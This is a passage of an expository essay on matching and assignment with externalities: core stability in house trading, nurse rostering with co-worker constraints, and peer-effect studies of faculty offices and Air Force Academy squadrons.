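| Dissolving | They all go back to their own houses | Empty |
| Myopic | They carry on with any trades that didn't involve the group | Only the TTC assignment |
| Prudent | They might do anything, so the group must gain in every case | Only the TTC assignment |
| Optimistic | They do whatever the group announces | Empty |

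Under the dissolving assumption, Ann and Bob expect Dan to return to d. They would then have their favourite houses and no drummer, which is the best they could do, so they block every other assignment. Cat and Dan block this one, because both would get better houses by swapping, so every assignment is blocked. The same happens under the optimistic assumption. Under the other two assumptions, Ann and Bob must allow for Cat and Dan swapping anyway, so they gain nothing by breaking away.

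The dissolving assumption also gives people an odd power to block trades that don't involve them. In an example by Graziano and colleagues, two owners want to swap and a third already owns her favourite house. She prefers that they don't swap, so she "breaks away" on her own and keeps her house, which cancels the swap.

Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi proved that prudence always produces the largest core and optimism the smallest. In their example, two owners consider swapping while three others pass their houses around in a ring. The two would gain if the ring broke up, continued or reversed direction. But one other reaction would leave one of them worse off than before, so they break away under every assumption except prudence.

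In random markets too, Piazza and Torres-Martinez (2024), in *Coalitional stability in matching problems with externalities and random preferences*, found that a stable outcome becomes more likely as groups evaluate their deviations more prudently. Stability of this kind is somewhat unconvincing, since it relies on people fearing reactions that may be absurd. For firms and workers who can pay each other, Gudmundsson and Habis (2017), in *Assignment games with externalities revisited*, call the existence of stable outcomes under pessimism a "knife-edge result".

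### Putting one's own house first

Hong and Park call preferences *egocentric* if an owner's own house always comes first. Formally, each owner $i$ has a strict ranking $\succ_i^H$ of the houses, and for any two assignments with $\pi(i) \ne \pi'(i)$,

$$\pi \succ_i \pi' \iff \pi(i) \succ_i^H \pi'(i).$$

With egocentric preferences, $i$ cares about other people's houses only when comparing assignments that give $i$ the same house. Ann and Bob have such preferences, so this restriction alone doesn't guarantee a nonempty core under the dissolving assumption. Hong and Park therefore disregard a breakaway if its members keep the same houses and the outsiders would want to restore the original assignment. This rules out Ann and Bob's threat, because Cat and Dan would swap again.

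With that amendment, Hong and Park proved that the TTC assignment is always in the core when preferences are egocentric. It is also in the core under the myopic assumption, which needs no amendment. The proof is close to the one without externalities. If some member of a deviating group gets a different house than under TTC, it must be a better one, and TTC rules that out. If every member gets the same house as under TTC, the group can only gain by stopping outsiders' trades. The outsiders would restore those trades under the amended dissolving assumption, and the trades would never stop under the myopic one.

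The TTC assignment is also *stable*, meaning that no group wants to trade again after everyone has moved. (Exchange stability is a related condition that considers only pairs.) With externalities, stability is more demanding than Pareto optimality. If only Ann and Bob swap, the result is Pareto optimal, since any change would give one of them a worse house or put Dan on their street. But the result isn't stable, because Cat and Dan would both gain by swapping and nobody can stop them.

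Externalities give an owner a new reason to lie, since she might misreport to change who gets the other houses while keeping her own. Hong and Park proved that this never works under TTC, because a misreport that doesn't change the liar's house doesn't change anyone else's either. For example, Ann can't move Dan off the street without giving up b. On egocentric preferences, TTC is the only strategyproof procedure that is stable and gives nobody a worse house than she brought.

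Assignments other than TTC's can satisfy the same core and stability conditions, unless the people whose trades affect a bystander always agree on whether those trades are good. An owner who keeps her house can also end up worse off than if nobody had traded, because TTC protects the quality of her house but not of her street.

The larger problem is that egocentric preferences exclude many of the cases that make peer effects interesting. Nurse A prefers the early shift but would give it up to work with her friend, so she doesn't always rank the same shift first. Graziano and colleagues make a similar point about housing, where living near relatives can matter more than a house's size, view or floor.

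### When one group's gain is everyone's gain

Graziano and colleagues also study egocentric preferences, which they call "compatible". They prove that with such preferences, the stable assignments are the same as in the market without externalities, so at least one exists. They also prove that from any unstable assignment, some group can reach a stable one in a single round of trading.

They get the same two results from a quite different condition, which they call coalitional altruism. The stronger form requires that whenever a group rearranges its houses and every member prefers the result, everyone outside the group prefers it too. Every trade that a group wants therefore benefits everybody, so a series of such trades can never return to an earlier assignment. There are finitely many assignments, so the trading must stop, and it can only stop at a stable one.

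A weaker form is enough for their theorem. Suppose everyone in one group prefers assignment $\pi$ to assignment $\rho$, and a separate group then improves on $\pi$ by trading among themselves. The first group may like the result less than $\pi$, but they must still prefer it to $\rho$.

Unlike the requirement that preferences be egocentric, these conditions allow people to care more about someone else's house than their own. In one example, a trader always prefers whatever is better for another trader. The conditions might suit close relatives dividing an inheritance, but they don't suit rivals or anyone else who can lose from a trade that others want. Cat and Dan's swap violates the stronger condition because it benefits both of them but brings the drums to Ann and Bob's street.

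### Working out how others will react

All four assumptions fix how outsiders react, or the range of their possible reactions, regardless of what the outsiders want. In *Rationalizable Behavior in Matching with Externalities*, Nicolò, Salmaso and Saulle (2026) instead derive the plausible reactions from everyone's preferences. They study two-sided matching, such as matching workers with employers, where one person or a pair can break away. The usual assumption there is that abandoned partners stay single and all other pairs stay together.

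Their main example has three brothers and one employer with a single job. The employer likes the eldest best, then the middle brother, and would rather leave the job vacant than hire the youngest. The eldest most wants nobody to be hired, but would rather have the job himself than see a brother get it. The middle brother most wants the youngest to be hired, then himself, then the eldest, then nobody.

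Under the usual assumption, no outcome is stable. If the eldest has the job, he quits because he expects it to stay vacant. The employer and the middle brother would then agree on a contract, but the eldest would break it up by taking the job back. If the youngest has the job, the employer fires him.

Nicolò and colleagues remove unreasonable expectations step by step. Nobody can expect the employer to hire the youngest brother, since she prefers a vacancy to hiring him. The middle brother has no reason to hold out for that, so he will accept the job if the eldest leaves it. The eldest can work this out, so he can't expect the job to stay vacant if he quits. He prefers having the job to seeing the middle brother get it, so he stays, and the match is stable.

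They proved that, for any preferences, this process leaves at least one stable matching, and that at least one of the stable matchings is Pareto optimal. People break away only if they would gain under every expectation that survives, so the process keeps part of the prudent assumption. It also requires everyone to know everyone else's preferences, and it sometimes eliminates no expectations. For example, when two friends want to marry the same woman but each would rather see the other marry her, every expectation survives and either marriage is stable.

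The theorem doesn't cover groups who trade houses, but the same reasoning applies to Ann and Bob. Whatever they do with their houses, Cat and Dan each get a better house by swapping, so Ann and Bob have no good reason to expect Dan to return to his own house.

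## 1976 to now: co-workers in nurse and shift rosters

A head nurse or a computer program assigns all the shifts on a hospital ward, usually for several weeks at a time. Operations researchers call this the nurse rostering problem. Nobody owns a shift, whereas house owners decide for themselves whether to trade. Each nurse receives a bundle of perhaps twenty shifts a month, so she can work with a friend on some days but not others.

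### Rosters without colleagues

Two papers in the same 1976 issue of *Operations Research* treated rostering as a mathematical optimisation problem. In *Scheduling Nursing Personnel According to Nursing Preference*, Warner chose a schedule for each nurse over four or six weeks, with a minimum number of nurses from each skill class on every shift. The objective scored nurses' preferences about the length of work stretches, rotation between shifts and days off, all of which concern a nurse's own working pattern. *Nurse Scheduling Using Mathematical Programming* balanced staffing levels against individual nurses' preferences, and compared its schedules with a hospital's own schedules for one unit over six months.

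GAMSPy's *Nurses Assignment Problem (NURSES)*, a worked example for an optimisation package, shows what such a model looks like today. Let $x_{ns}$ be 1 if nurse $n$ works shift $s$ and 0 if not. If shift $s$ lasts $d_s$ hours and needs at least $r_s$ nurses, the basic rules are

$$\sum_n x_{ns} \ge r_s, \qquad \sum_s d_s\, x_{ns} \le 40, \qquad x_{ns} + x_{nt} \le 1 \text{ if shifts } s \text{ and } t \text{ overlap},$$

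where 40 is the maximum number of hours in a week. These are *hard constraints*, which every roster must satisfy. A *soft constraint*, such as a request for a free Friday, can give way at a price. The usual objective is to minimise $\sum_c w_c v_c$, where $v_c$ measures how badly the roster breaks soft constraint $c$ and $w_c$ is the weight of that constraint. Smet (2015), in *Nurse rostering*, found that most academic work on rostering uses such a weighted sum.

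Some simple versions are easy to solve. For the case when each nurse must work a set number of days and has preferences only about her own shifts, Smet turned the problem into a network flow problem, which computers solve quickly.

### Keeping pairs apart or together

Smet's thesis comes from a Belgian research group with long experience of hospital rostering. Greet Vanden Berghe, one of the thesis supervisors, had worked on the subject with Edmund Burke and Patrick De Causmaecker. Vanden Berghe's *An Advanced Model and Novel Meta-heuristic Solution Methods to Personnel Scheduling* describes Plane, a rostering system built for Belgian hospitals. Smet's model has two kinds of rules about co-workers. A *collaboration constraint* keeps particular people together or apart, and a *training constraint* sets a ratio between experienced and inexperienced staff.

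The common rules about co-workers all have a simple form. GAMS's *A Nurse Scheduling Problem*, a published model with 54 nurses and 54 shifts in a week, lists two pairs of nurses who must work together and eleven pairs who must not.

| Rule on shift $s$ | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Keep nurses $n$ and $m$ apart | $x_{ns} + x_{ms} \le 1$ |
| Keep nurses $n$ and $m$ together | $x_{ns} = x_{ms}$ |
| Trainee $t$ needs a supervisor from group $M$ | $x_{ts} \le \sum_{m \in M} x_{ms}$ |
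| At least one senior for every five juniors | $\sum_{\text{seniors}} x_{ns} \ge 0.2 \sum_{\text{juniors}} x_{ns}$ |

The first two rules depend on who the colleagues are, while the last two depend only on how many people of each type are present, so any qualified colleague will do.

A rule may keep two co-workers apart for reasons other than dislike. Smet gives the example of family members who ask for different shifts so that one of them can always look after the children.

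GAMSPy describes the pairs in its version as nurses who "prefer to work together", but under the equation for pairs, neither can work without the other. In the GAMS data, Isabelle is on holiday on Monday and Thursday, and her partner Dee on Tuesday and Friday, so the two can work only on Wednesday, Saturday and Sunday. Isabelle also can't work with Jemma, Bethanie or Vickie, because Dee can't. Two friends who like sharing shifts might well object to these restrictions.

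Prohibited pairs can make it hard even to find a valid roster. Suppose a ward must divide its nurses among three shifts of any size on a single day. Deciding whether it can keep every prohibited pair apart is the same problem as deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, which is NP-hard. Real rosters with only a few prohibited pairs can still be easy to solve. In GAMSPy's example, which has 32 nurses and 42 shifts, a standard solver found the best roster in about a quarter of a second.

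*The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes software on trial in six of the Japanese hospital's 19 wards. Under a hard rule, the software must keep prohibited pairs of nurses apart. Under a soft rule, it tries to put recommended pairs, such as a mentor and a novice, on the same shifts. Nabeshima and colleagues refined the rules over about a year by generating four-week rosters for the obstetrics and gynaecology ward and asking its head nurse what was wrong with them.

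Nabeshima and colleagues tested the software on 50 artificial problems modelled on the hospital's wards, and in 60% of them no roster could satisfy every hard constraint. In those cases the software allows violations at a high penalty, so it could put a prohibited pair on the same shift if the alternatives were worse.

### Putting a value on company

None of the constraints in the table expresses a wish to work with a friend *if it doesn't cost too much*. For that, the objective needs a value $w_{nm}$ for each shift that nurses $n$ and $m$ share:

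$$\sum_s \sum_{n<m} w_{nm}\, x_{ns}\, x_{ms}.$$

As in the quadratic assignment problem, the objective contains products of two variables. The product $x_{ns}x_{ms}$ is 1 only if nurses $n$ and $m$ both work shift $s$. The value $w_{nm}$ combines what each gains from the other's company, so it would be 4 for A and B in the four-nurse example. It is negative for a pair who would rather stay apart.

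Many solvers work best with linear expressions. The standard remedy is to replace each product with a new variable $y_{nms}$ and add the inequalities

$$y_{nms} \le x_{ns}, \qquad y_{nms} \le x_{ms}, \qquad y_{nms} \ge x_{ns} + x_{ms} - 1, \qquad y_{nms} \ge 0.$$

If both nurses work the shift, the third inequality forces $y_{nms}$ to be 1. If either is absent, one of the first two forces it to be 0. The new variable therefore always equals the product. When $w_{nm}$ is positive, the solver makes $y_{nms}$ as large as the constraints allow, so the first two inequalities are enough. When $w_{nm}$ is negative, the last two are enough.

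This makes the problem much larger. A ward with 30 nurses has $30 \times 29 / 2 = 435$ pairs. With three shifts a day for four weeks, there are 84 shifts and $435 \times 84 = 36{,}540$ products, compared with $30 \times 84 = 2{,}520$ variables in the original problem. If every pair needs the first three inequalities on every shift, that adds 109,620 constraints. If only ten pairs have strong feelings about each other, 840 products are enough.

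Writing the problem in linear form also doesn't make it easy to solve. Solvers usually get a bound on the best roster by allowing fractions, such as half a nurse on a shift. Suppose three nurses all dislike each other and each must work either early or late. Any roster without fractions puts at least two of them on the same shift. But if each works half of each shift, $x_{ns} + x_{ms} - 1 = 0$ for every pair, so every $y_{nms}$ can be 0 and there is no penalty for the dislike. The bound is then too loose to rule out many rosters.

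The formula also gives the tenth shared shift the same value as the first. That may be wrong for friends, who might be happy with one shift a week together, or for a novice who needs her mentor less as she learns. A ward could instead set a target number of shared shifts and penalise shortfalls. The Yamanashi software squares the deviation from a target in soft constraints of this kind, which favours rosters that spread shortfalls across pairs. If one pair misses its target by four shifts, the penalty is 16, but if two pairs miss theirs by two shifts each, the total penalty is 8.

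Somebody still has to choose the weights of the constraints, and Smet proposes estimating them from old rosters. Each weight is the share of occasions on which the ward respected the constraint. If two friends who want to work together could have shared 40 shifts and did so on 10, their wish would get a weight of 0.25. This saves head nurses from inventing numbers but, as Smet acknowledges, a constraint can get a low weight because it was hard to arrange, even if it was important. If the friends had small children and could rarely work at the same time, their wish would get a low weight however much they cared. Asking the nurses directly can make the weights too high, since they can exaggerate.

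### What staff ask for

The preferences that rostering systems collect are usually about shifts and days off. In *Accommodating individual preferences in nurse scheduling via auctions and optimization* (2009), De Grano and colleagues let nurses bid points for the shifts and rest days they wanted. They then used an optimisation model to assign shifts to the highest bidders as far as the hospital's requirements allowed.

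Points let a nurse show how much she wants a particular Friday off, but a bid for a shift can't depend on who else gets it. If a nurse values Friday's late shift at 3 points alone and 5 with a friend, she has to guess whether the friend will win it too. If she bids 5 and only she wins, she has bid more than the shift is worth to her, but if she bids 3, she may lose a shift that would have been worth 5 with her friend there.

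*Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2021) reports on scheduling requests in a German retirement community. For nine months, a team that began with fifteen people could enter wishes on a shared tablet and settle conflicts among themselves. Eleven workers entered 105 wishes, of which 62 were for whole days off, 24 for free afternoons and 19 for free mornings. None was about colleagues, but the app only accepted requests for time off.

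The researchers had also picked this team partly because managers reported no major personal conflicts in it. Even so, its leader considered who disliked working with whom when she finished the roster: "This one doesn't like to work with that one." She also avoided putting all the strong workers on the same weekend. Smet similarly describes head nurses who, without any written rule, keep apart two nurses who don't get along. A count of formal requests would not include any of these decisions.

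It would also miss wishes that people are too embarrassed to submit. One worker saw her partner only every second weekend but made just one request in nine months. She felt too proud to ask for time off to visit a Christmas market, although she thought her colleagues wouldn't mind.

Nurses can also care who has the same days off. When the German staff planned a trip to the Oktoberfest, two nurses wanted to go but only one could be spared, so the general manager drew lots. The loser said she wouldn't have wanted to go without the other anyway. A roster could represent such a wish with the product $(1-x_{ns})(1-x_{ms})$, which is 1 when both nurses are free.

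Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, held four focus groups with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff in German-speaking Switzerland. Eighteen participants stressed fairness and a say in the schedule, and sixteen wanted flexibility and autonomy, such as being able to swap shifts. Choice of colleagues wasn't among the main themes, but none of the central questions for nurses was about colleagues. Those questions covered time off, shift lengths, scheduling difficulties and possible improvements. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers.

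In England, Barker (2025) interviewed 17 nursing staff and five nurse managers, and held a group interview with six hospital directors. The staff cared most about consistent and predictable shifts, rest, and enjoyment at work, including good teamwork. One manager said that with only three people on a shift, one upset colleague could affect everyone. Yet nurses often kept long shifts, which give more days off, though they saw that these shifts left less room for teamwork. This is the best evidence here on how staff weigh colleagues against time off, and they usually choose time off. But it concerns how well a team works together, and a nurse who cares little about that could still want to avoid a particular person.

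At Yamanashi, some nurses said the software gave them more chances to work with a range of colleagues. Nabeshima and colleagues don't report how many said so, or whether the rosters mixed people more. The complaints were about demanding shift patterns and the distribution of night shifts and consecutive days off.

All this is thin evidence about how much staff care who they work with. Their requests are mostly about hours and days off, but that is also what most of the systems and interviews were designed to cover. None of these studies measured the trade-off directly by offering nurses a choice between, say, an extra free weekend and a month of shifts with a friend.

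### What makes a roster fair

The most common measure of fairness in rosters is an even workload. GAMS adds up how far each nurse's hours are above or below the average and penalises the total. GAMSPy does the same with the number of shifts and compares the result with a roster chosen only to minimise salaries.

| | Lowest salaries only | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Total salaries | 29,508 | 29,508 |
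| Standard deviation of shifts per nurse | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation of hours per nurse | 2.47 | 1.41 |

Balancing did not raise the salary bill in this example, because many rosters had the same bill and some were much more even than others. The Yamanashi software also evens out less obvious differences, such as how many weekends and public holidays each nurse has off.

A second approach is to grant requests evenly. A roster that grants the most requests in total may give one nurse everything she wants and another nothing. *A heuristic algorithm for nurse scheduling with balanced preference satisfaction* (2011) therefore tries to reduce the differences between individual rosters.

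In earlier research that Uhde and colleagues summarise, healthcare workers wanted equal numbers of free weekends, but when two people wanted the same day off, they thought it should go to the one who needed it more. They also considered a joint decision fairer than a computer's, whether or not they got the day off.

None of these measures counts the quality of a nurse's co-workers. Rules about skills ensure that each shift has enough experienced staff, but they don't prevent the same nurse from always getting the weakest team. Suppose Pia, Quinn, Rosa and Tess work for six days, two on early and two on late each day. In one roster, Pia always works with Quinn, and Rosa with Tess. In another, the pairs rotate so that everyone works with each colleague twice. Each nurse can have three early and three late shifts in both rosters, so hours and shift types are even.

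Now suppose that everyone finds Quinn difficult to work with.

| Shifts with Quinn | Pia | Rosa | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotating pairs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Somebody has to work with Quinn every day, so her company is like a chore that the ward must share out. The fixed roster gives all of it to Pia, and the usual measures don't notice. (If only Pia minded, the ward could keep her away from Quinn altogether and still give everyone three early and three late shifts.)

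A ward could measure this by adding up how much each nurse likes her colleagues across all her shifts, then reducing the differences between nurses' totals. Like social welfare, this requires a common scale, and nurses can gain by claiming to dislike more people than they do. The swap test doesn't require a common scale. Under the fixed roster, Pia envies Rosa because if they swapped whole schedules, Pia would work with Tess every day and never with Quinn. Under the rotating roster, Pia would still work with Quinn twice after swapping with either Rosa or Tess, so if she cares only about how often she works with Quinn, she envies neither of them.

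## 2011 to 2013: social networks, faculty offices and student squadrons

An objective that rewards placing people with peers who suit them needs a value for each pair of people, and none of the rostering studies measured these values. A 2012 study of professors choosing offices estimated how much they valued having particular colleagues nearby. An experiment at the US Air Force Academy, published in 2013, used estimated peer effects to design groups of students, but the weakest students' grades fell instead of rising. In both studies, people could rearrange themselves after the assignment, by trading offices or choosing friends. A theoretical paper from 2011 shows what happens when people swap places.

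### Swapping until nobody wants to

Bodine-Baron, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Effects and Stability in Matching Markets*, study the assignment of students to university houses, each with a fixed number of places. Student $s$ values house $h$ at $D_s(h)$ and the company of student $t$ at $w_{st}$, and her utility is the sum of her values for her house and her housemates, as in the formula for peers who share an item. In this model, friendship is symmetric, $w_{st} = w_{ts}$, and never negative. Houses also have preferences, for example for a mix of subjects, and the utility $U_h$ of house $h$ can depend in any way on the set of students who live there.

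An assignment is *two-sided exchange stable* if no swap of houses between two students would leave both students and both houses at least as well off, and at least one of the four better off. An empty place counts as a student with no friends and no preferences, so moving to a vacancy is also a swap. This condition is weaker than the core, because only pairs can deviate and nobody can leave the university.

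A stable assignment always exists. To prove this, add up the houses' utilities, the students' values for their houses, and the value of every friendship within a house, counting each friendship once:

$$\Phi(\pi) = \sum_h U_h(\pi) + \sum_s D_s(\pi(s)) + \sum_{\text{pairs } \{s,t\} \text{ sharing a house}} w_{st}.$$

When two students swap, only their friendships with other people start or stop counting. The last sum therefore changes by what the two students gain or lose in company. The other sums change by what they gain or lose in housing and by what the two houses gain or lose. So $\Phi$ changes by the total gain of the two students and two houses, which is positive for every swap they accept. There are finitely many assignments, so $\Phi$ can't rise forever, and the swapping must end at a stable assignment.

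The proof requires symmetry. Suppose there are two houses with two places each. Sam wants to live with Tom, Tom wants to live apart from Sam, and the other two students don't care. If Sam and Tom live apart, Sam gains by swapping with Tom's housemate. If they live together, Tom gains by swapping with someone in the other house. Neither swap hurts the other student, so no assignment is stable. Two students who dislike each other equally cause no such problem.

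Stability doesn't guarantee high welfare, because students can move without their friends' consent. Suppose a student leaves a friend for an empty place in a house worth 3 more to her, and the two value each other's company at 2. She gains 1, but the friend loses 2. Swaps can't lower total welfare if every house is full and all students agree on how much each house is worth. When two students swap, one's gain in housing is then the other's loss, so they only swap if the total value they get from their housemates doesn't fall, and their friends gain as much in total as they do. Under these conditions the assignment with the highest welfare is always stable.

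Much worse assignments can also be stable. Suppose two equally good houses have two places each. Ivy and Jon would each gain 50 from living together, Ivy and Kim would each gain 1, and so would Jon and Lee. If Ivy lives with Kim and Jon with Lee, welfare is 4, compared with 100 if Ivy and Jon live together. But Ivy can only join Jon by swapping with Lee, who would refuse because Lee would lose the 1 gained from living with Jon. Kim would refuse to swap with Jon for the same reason. Bodine-Baron and colleagues give a similar example, in which the ratio between the best welfare and the worst stable welfare can be arbitrarily large.

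They can limit this ratio when friendships are all equally strong. Suppose the houses have no preferences of their own and are all full, students agree on the houses' values, and these values are whole numbers. Every friendship is worth 1, every house has at least two places, and the houses are all the same size or all equally good. Then

$$\frac{\text{best welfare}}{\text{worst stable welfare}} \le 1 + 2(m-1)\gamma,$$

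where $m$ is the number of houses and $\gamma$ is the largest share of friendships that any assignment can keep within houses. With ten houses and $\gamma = 0.5$, the ratio is at most 10. That is a weak guarantee, but it doesn't get worse as the number of students grows, and some examples come arbitrarily close to the bound.

If friendships differ in strength, $\gamma$ in the bound becomes $\gamma + q_{\max} w_{\max} / D_\Delta$, where $q_{\max}$ is the size of the largest house, $w_{\max}$ is the value of the strongest friendship, and $D_\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between two houses. This bound is useless if two houses are equally good, as they are for Ivy and Jon.

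Bodine-Baron and colleagues also ran simulations with the real friendships of about 900 Caltech undergraduates and ten imaginary houses with random values. Making acceptable swaps until none were left quickly produced a stable assignment. A slower random search that sometimes made harmful swaps found assignments that were better, but by less than a factor of ten. Caltech students ranked only houses, so friends had a reason to collude on their rankings. Bodine-Baron and colleagues suggest asking students to name their friends too, although students could also misreport those.

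Nicolò and colleagues cite separate work on workers who have preferences over their colleagues. In 1997 Bhaskar Dutta and Jordi Massó showed that the core can be empty when workers have such preferences, and looked for restrictions that prevent this, such as workers caring first about the employer and only then about colleagues. In 2007 Federico Echenique and Bumin Yenmez gave a method that finds every core assignment if any exist. Marek Pycia's 2012 condition for stability is that any two people who could be together in either of two groups agree on which group is better. Pycia and Yenmez, in *Matching with Externalities*, later proved that stable matchings exist if people's choices satisfy a version of substitutability, which roughly means that one partner never becomes more attractive because another is available. Nicolò and colleagues note that this condition excludes couples who want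 jobs in the same area.

### How professors chose their offices

Ivy could have paid Lee to move. Baccara, İmrohoroğlu and colleagues (2012), in *A Field Study on Matching with Network Externalities*, studied an assignment in which such payments were possible. A US professional school was renovating a building with 74 offices for faculty from four departments. Chaired professors and department chairs chose first, followed by full, associate and assistant professors, in random order within each rank. Everyone chose on the same day and could see all earlier choices.

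Professors could trade their places in the order before the draft and their offices afterwards, and could pay each other from research funds. Nobody traded places. After the draft, one pair swapped offices, three people moved in a chain when someone left the building, and one person took a vacant office. The swap and the chain involved payments.

Baccara and colleagues had data on 73 of the professors. They found the professors' departments and joint papers on the web, and asked them in a survey whom they regularly had lunch with and whom they met socially outside the school. Only 36 people completed the survey, but they named others, so the friendship network covered 54. Two offices counted as neighbours if their doors were less than 30 feet apart.

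The simplest analysis compares the office chosen at each turn with the others still free. It estimates how much each feature raised the chance of choosing an office over an otherwise identical one.

| Feature of the office | Increase in chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Faces west, usually with a better view | 38% |
| On the highest floor still available | 29% |
| Large corner office | 24% |
| Each department colleague already next door | 23% |
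| Each coauthor already next door | 19% |

By this measure, a coauthor was worth about half as much as a westward view, though the coauthor estimate is the least certain in the table. The method also assumes that professors considered only the colleagues who had already chosen, but a professor might have picked an empty corridor because she expected her coauthors to follow.

A second analysis avoids this problem by using only the final assignment. Baccara and colleagues simulated the draft 100,000 times with professors who cared only about physical features, and compared the results with the real assignment.

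| Neighbouring pairs | Real assignment | Average in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Same department | 80 | 63 |
| Coauthors | 14 | 6 |
| Friends | 15 | 7 |

Friends could also end up near each other because they like similar offices, but professors' survey answers about floors, views and sizes were not significantly correlated within any of the networks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that professors cared who was nearby. It doesn't show which relationships mattered, since many coauthors were also friends or in the same department.

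To separate them, Baccara and colleagues used the trades that did *not* happen. They assumed that in the final assignment no two professors $f$ and $g$ could both gain by swapping offices, even with a payment between them:

$$U_f(\pi) + U_g(\pi) \ge U_f(\pi^{f \leftrightarrow g}) + U_g(\pi^{f \leftrightarrow g}).$$

The researchers also assumed that all professors place the same value on an office's physical features. That value then cancels from both sides of each inequality, leaving only the values of the neighbours. The 72 professors still in the building form 2,556 pairs, and the researchers looked for the neighbour values that satisfied as many of the inequalities as possible. If a department colleague next door is worth 1, a coauthor is worth between 4 and 5. Within the friendship network, a coauthor who isn't a friend is worth 3 to 4.5, a friend who isn't a coauthor is worth at most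 0.5, and someone who is both is worth 6 to 9.4.

These results are very different from those of the first analysis, in which a coauthor was worth slightly less than a department colleague. The second analysis accounts for professors' ability to plan ahead and trade, but it treats every missing swap as evidence that the swap wasn't worth making. If professors found it awkward to offer a colleague money for an office, two friends might stay apart despite valuing each other's company. The estimates are also imprecise. For coauthors, the 95% confidence interval starts at 2.15 and has no upper limit. And because the value of the offices cancels out, this method can't be used to estimate how many colleagues a good view is worth.

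### A better arrangement of the same offices

If everyone agrees on which offices are best, the total value of the offices is the same however the school distributes them, so only the choice of neighbours affects welfare. Finding the best arrangement is then a quadratic assignment problem, like the one for factories. With 72 professors there are more than $10^{103}$ arrangements, so Baccara and colleagues used a search method that can find good solutions but can't confirm they are the best.

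They found an arrangement that raised the total value of neighbours by 183%. With the lowest plausible values for coauthors, the gain was 158%. These percentages exclude the value of the offices themselves, so total welfare would rise by a smaller proportion. The gain could also be smaller if some professors care less about neighbours than others do and had already chosen a good view over good neighbours.

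The better arrangement is also stable against paid swaps, so payments alone don't prevent a group from getting stuck in a poor assignment. Larger trades would help, but slowly. A single trade that all three or four participants would accept raised the value of neighbours by 1% to 1.4% on average. In simulations, it took roughly 150 to 190 random three-way trades to get close to the best arrangement found.

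### Designing squadrons at the Air Force Academy

A school that knew these values could choose the arrangement itself. In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) tested this idea at the US Air Force Academy, where first-year students belong to squadrons of about 30 classmates. Squadron members live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have little contact with first-years in other squadrons. All first-years take the same core courses and exams, so their grades are easy to compare.

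The Academy had long assigned students to squadrons at random, apart from spreading women, minorities, athletes and some other groups evenly. This made it possible to estimate peer effects without worrying that good students had chosen each other. Carrell and colleagues divided students into thirds by the grades they could expect from their test scores and backgrounds. In simplified form, their regression was

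$$\text{GPA}_i = X_i\beta + b_t H_i + c_t L_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where GPA is the grade point average and $X_i$ describes student $i$'s own characteristics. $H_i$ and $L_i$ are the shares of her squadron mates in the top and bottom quarters of the class on the verbal SAT, a university admissions test. The coefficients $b_t$ and $c_t$ can differ for each third $t$.

For the lowest third, $b_t$ was 0.464, so having 10 percentage points more high scorers in the squadron was associated with grades about 0.05 points higher. The other coefficients weren't statistically significant. This difference between students makes redesigning squadrons attractive, because if a strong student helped everyone equally, moving her would help her new squadron only as much as it hurt her old one.

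For the classes that entered in 2007 and 2008, the Academy assigned half the students to squadrons at random, as before. Its leaders wanted fewer students on academic probation, so a computer assigned the other half in a way meant to help the lowest third. It made the smallest share of high verbal scorers in any weak student's squadron as large as possible. This put weak students and high verbal scorers together in some squadrons, and most of the middle third in squadrons of their own.

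| Expected grades | Predicted effect on GPA | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Highest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The lowest third lost about as much as they had been predicted to gain. The loss fell just short of significance at the 5% level ($p = 0.055$), but it differed significantly from the predicted gain. The middle third's gain was significant, and the average effect over all students was almost exactly zero.

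Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. In 1,000 simulated experiments based on the original estimates, the effect on the lowest third was negative in 39 and significantly negative in only one. Peer effects hadn't disappeared at the Academy either, since the randomly assigned squadrons from the same years gave estimates similar to the original ones, though less precise.

### Friendships inside the squadrons

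Carrell and colleagues think the explanation is whom students chose as friends and study partners. They later asked students to name up to five of each from their first year. The table shows how the choices of the lowest third differed between designed and random squadrons, and the difference one would expect if students had picked at random within their squadrons.

| Type of person chosen | Expected difference (percentage points) | Actual difference (percentage points) |
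|---|---|---|
| Study partners from the lowest third | +12.5 | +17.1 |
| Study partners from the middle third | −10.5 | −21.4 |
| Study partners with high verbal scores | +10.3 | +6.4 |
| Friends from the lowest third | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Friends with high verbal scores | +11.2 | +0.4 |

Weak students in the designed squadrons had many more high scorers to befriend, but they made almost no additional high-scoring friends and befriended other weak students instead. Roommate records showed a similar pattern in the second semester, when students could choose whom to live with. Middle students had few weak students around them, and their grades improved.

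This evidence is limited because only about a quarter of the students answered the survey, and they were recalling their first year one or two years later. Weak students also had more weak study partners mostly because the design put more weak students in their squadrons. They had no fewer high-scoring study partners than weak students in random squadrons did. The largest change was a drop in study partners from the middle third. Carrell and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a related explanation, that weak students need middle students in order to benefit from their peers.

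Whichever explanation is right, the coefficient of 0.464 depended on how the Academy formed its squadrons. Suppose a weak student's grade rises by $k\,p(c)$, where $c$ is the composition of her squadron and $p(c)$ is the share of strong students among the people she studies with. A regression on past squadrons measures how $k\,p(c)$ changes with the small, random differences in $c$ among them. Even if $k$ is fixed, $p$ can behave differently when an algorithm fills a squadron with weak and strong students and removes those in between.

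The old data showed no sign of this. Chance had already produced squadrons with shares of high scorers as large as those in the designed squadrons, but few of them also had many weak students. Only 95 of the 4,638 records for students in the lowest third came from squadrons where the lowest and highest thirds each made up more than 40% of the student's squadron mates. Those students did slightly better than average, but the difference was not significant.

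The same caution applies to any model with a fixed value $w_{st}$ for each pair. The improved office plan, for example, assumes that professors would keep the same coauthors after moving, although new neighbours might start writing together and former neighbours might stop.

### Replies and later tests

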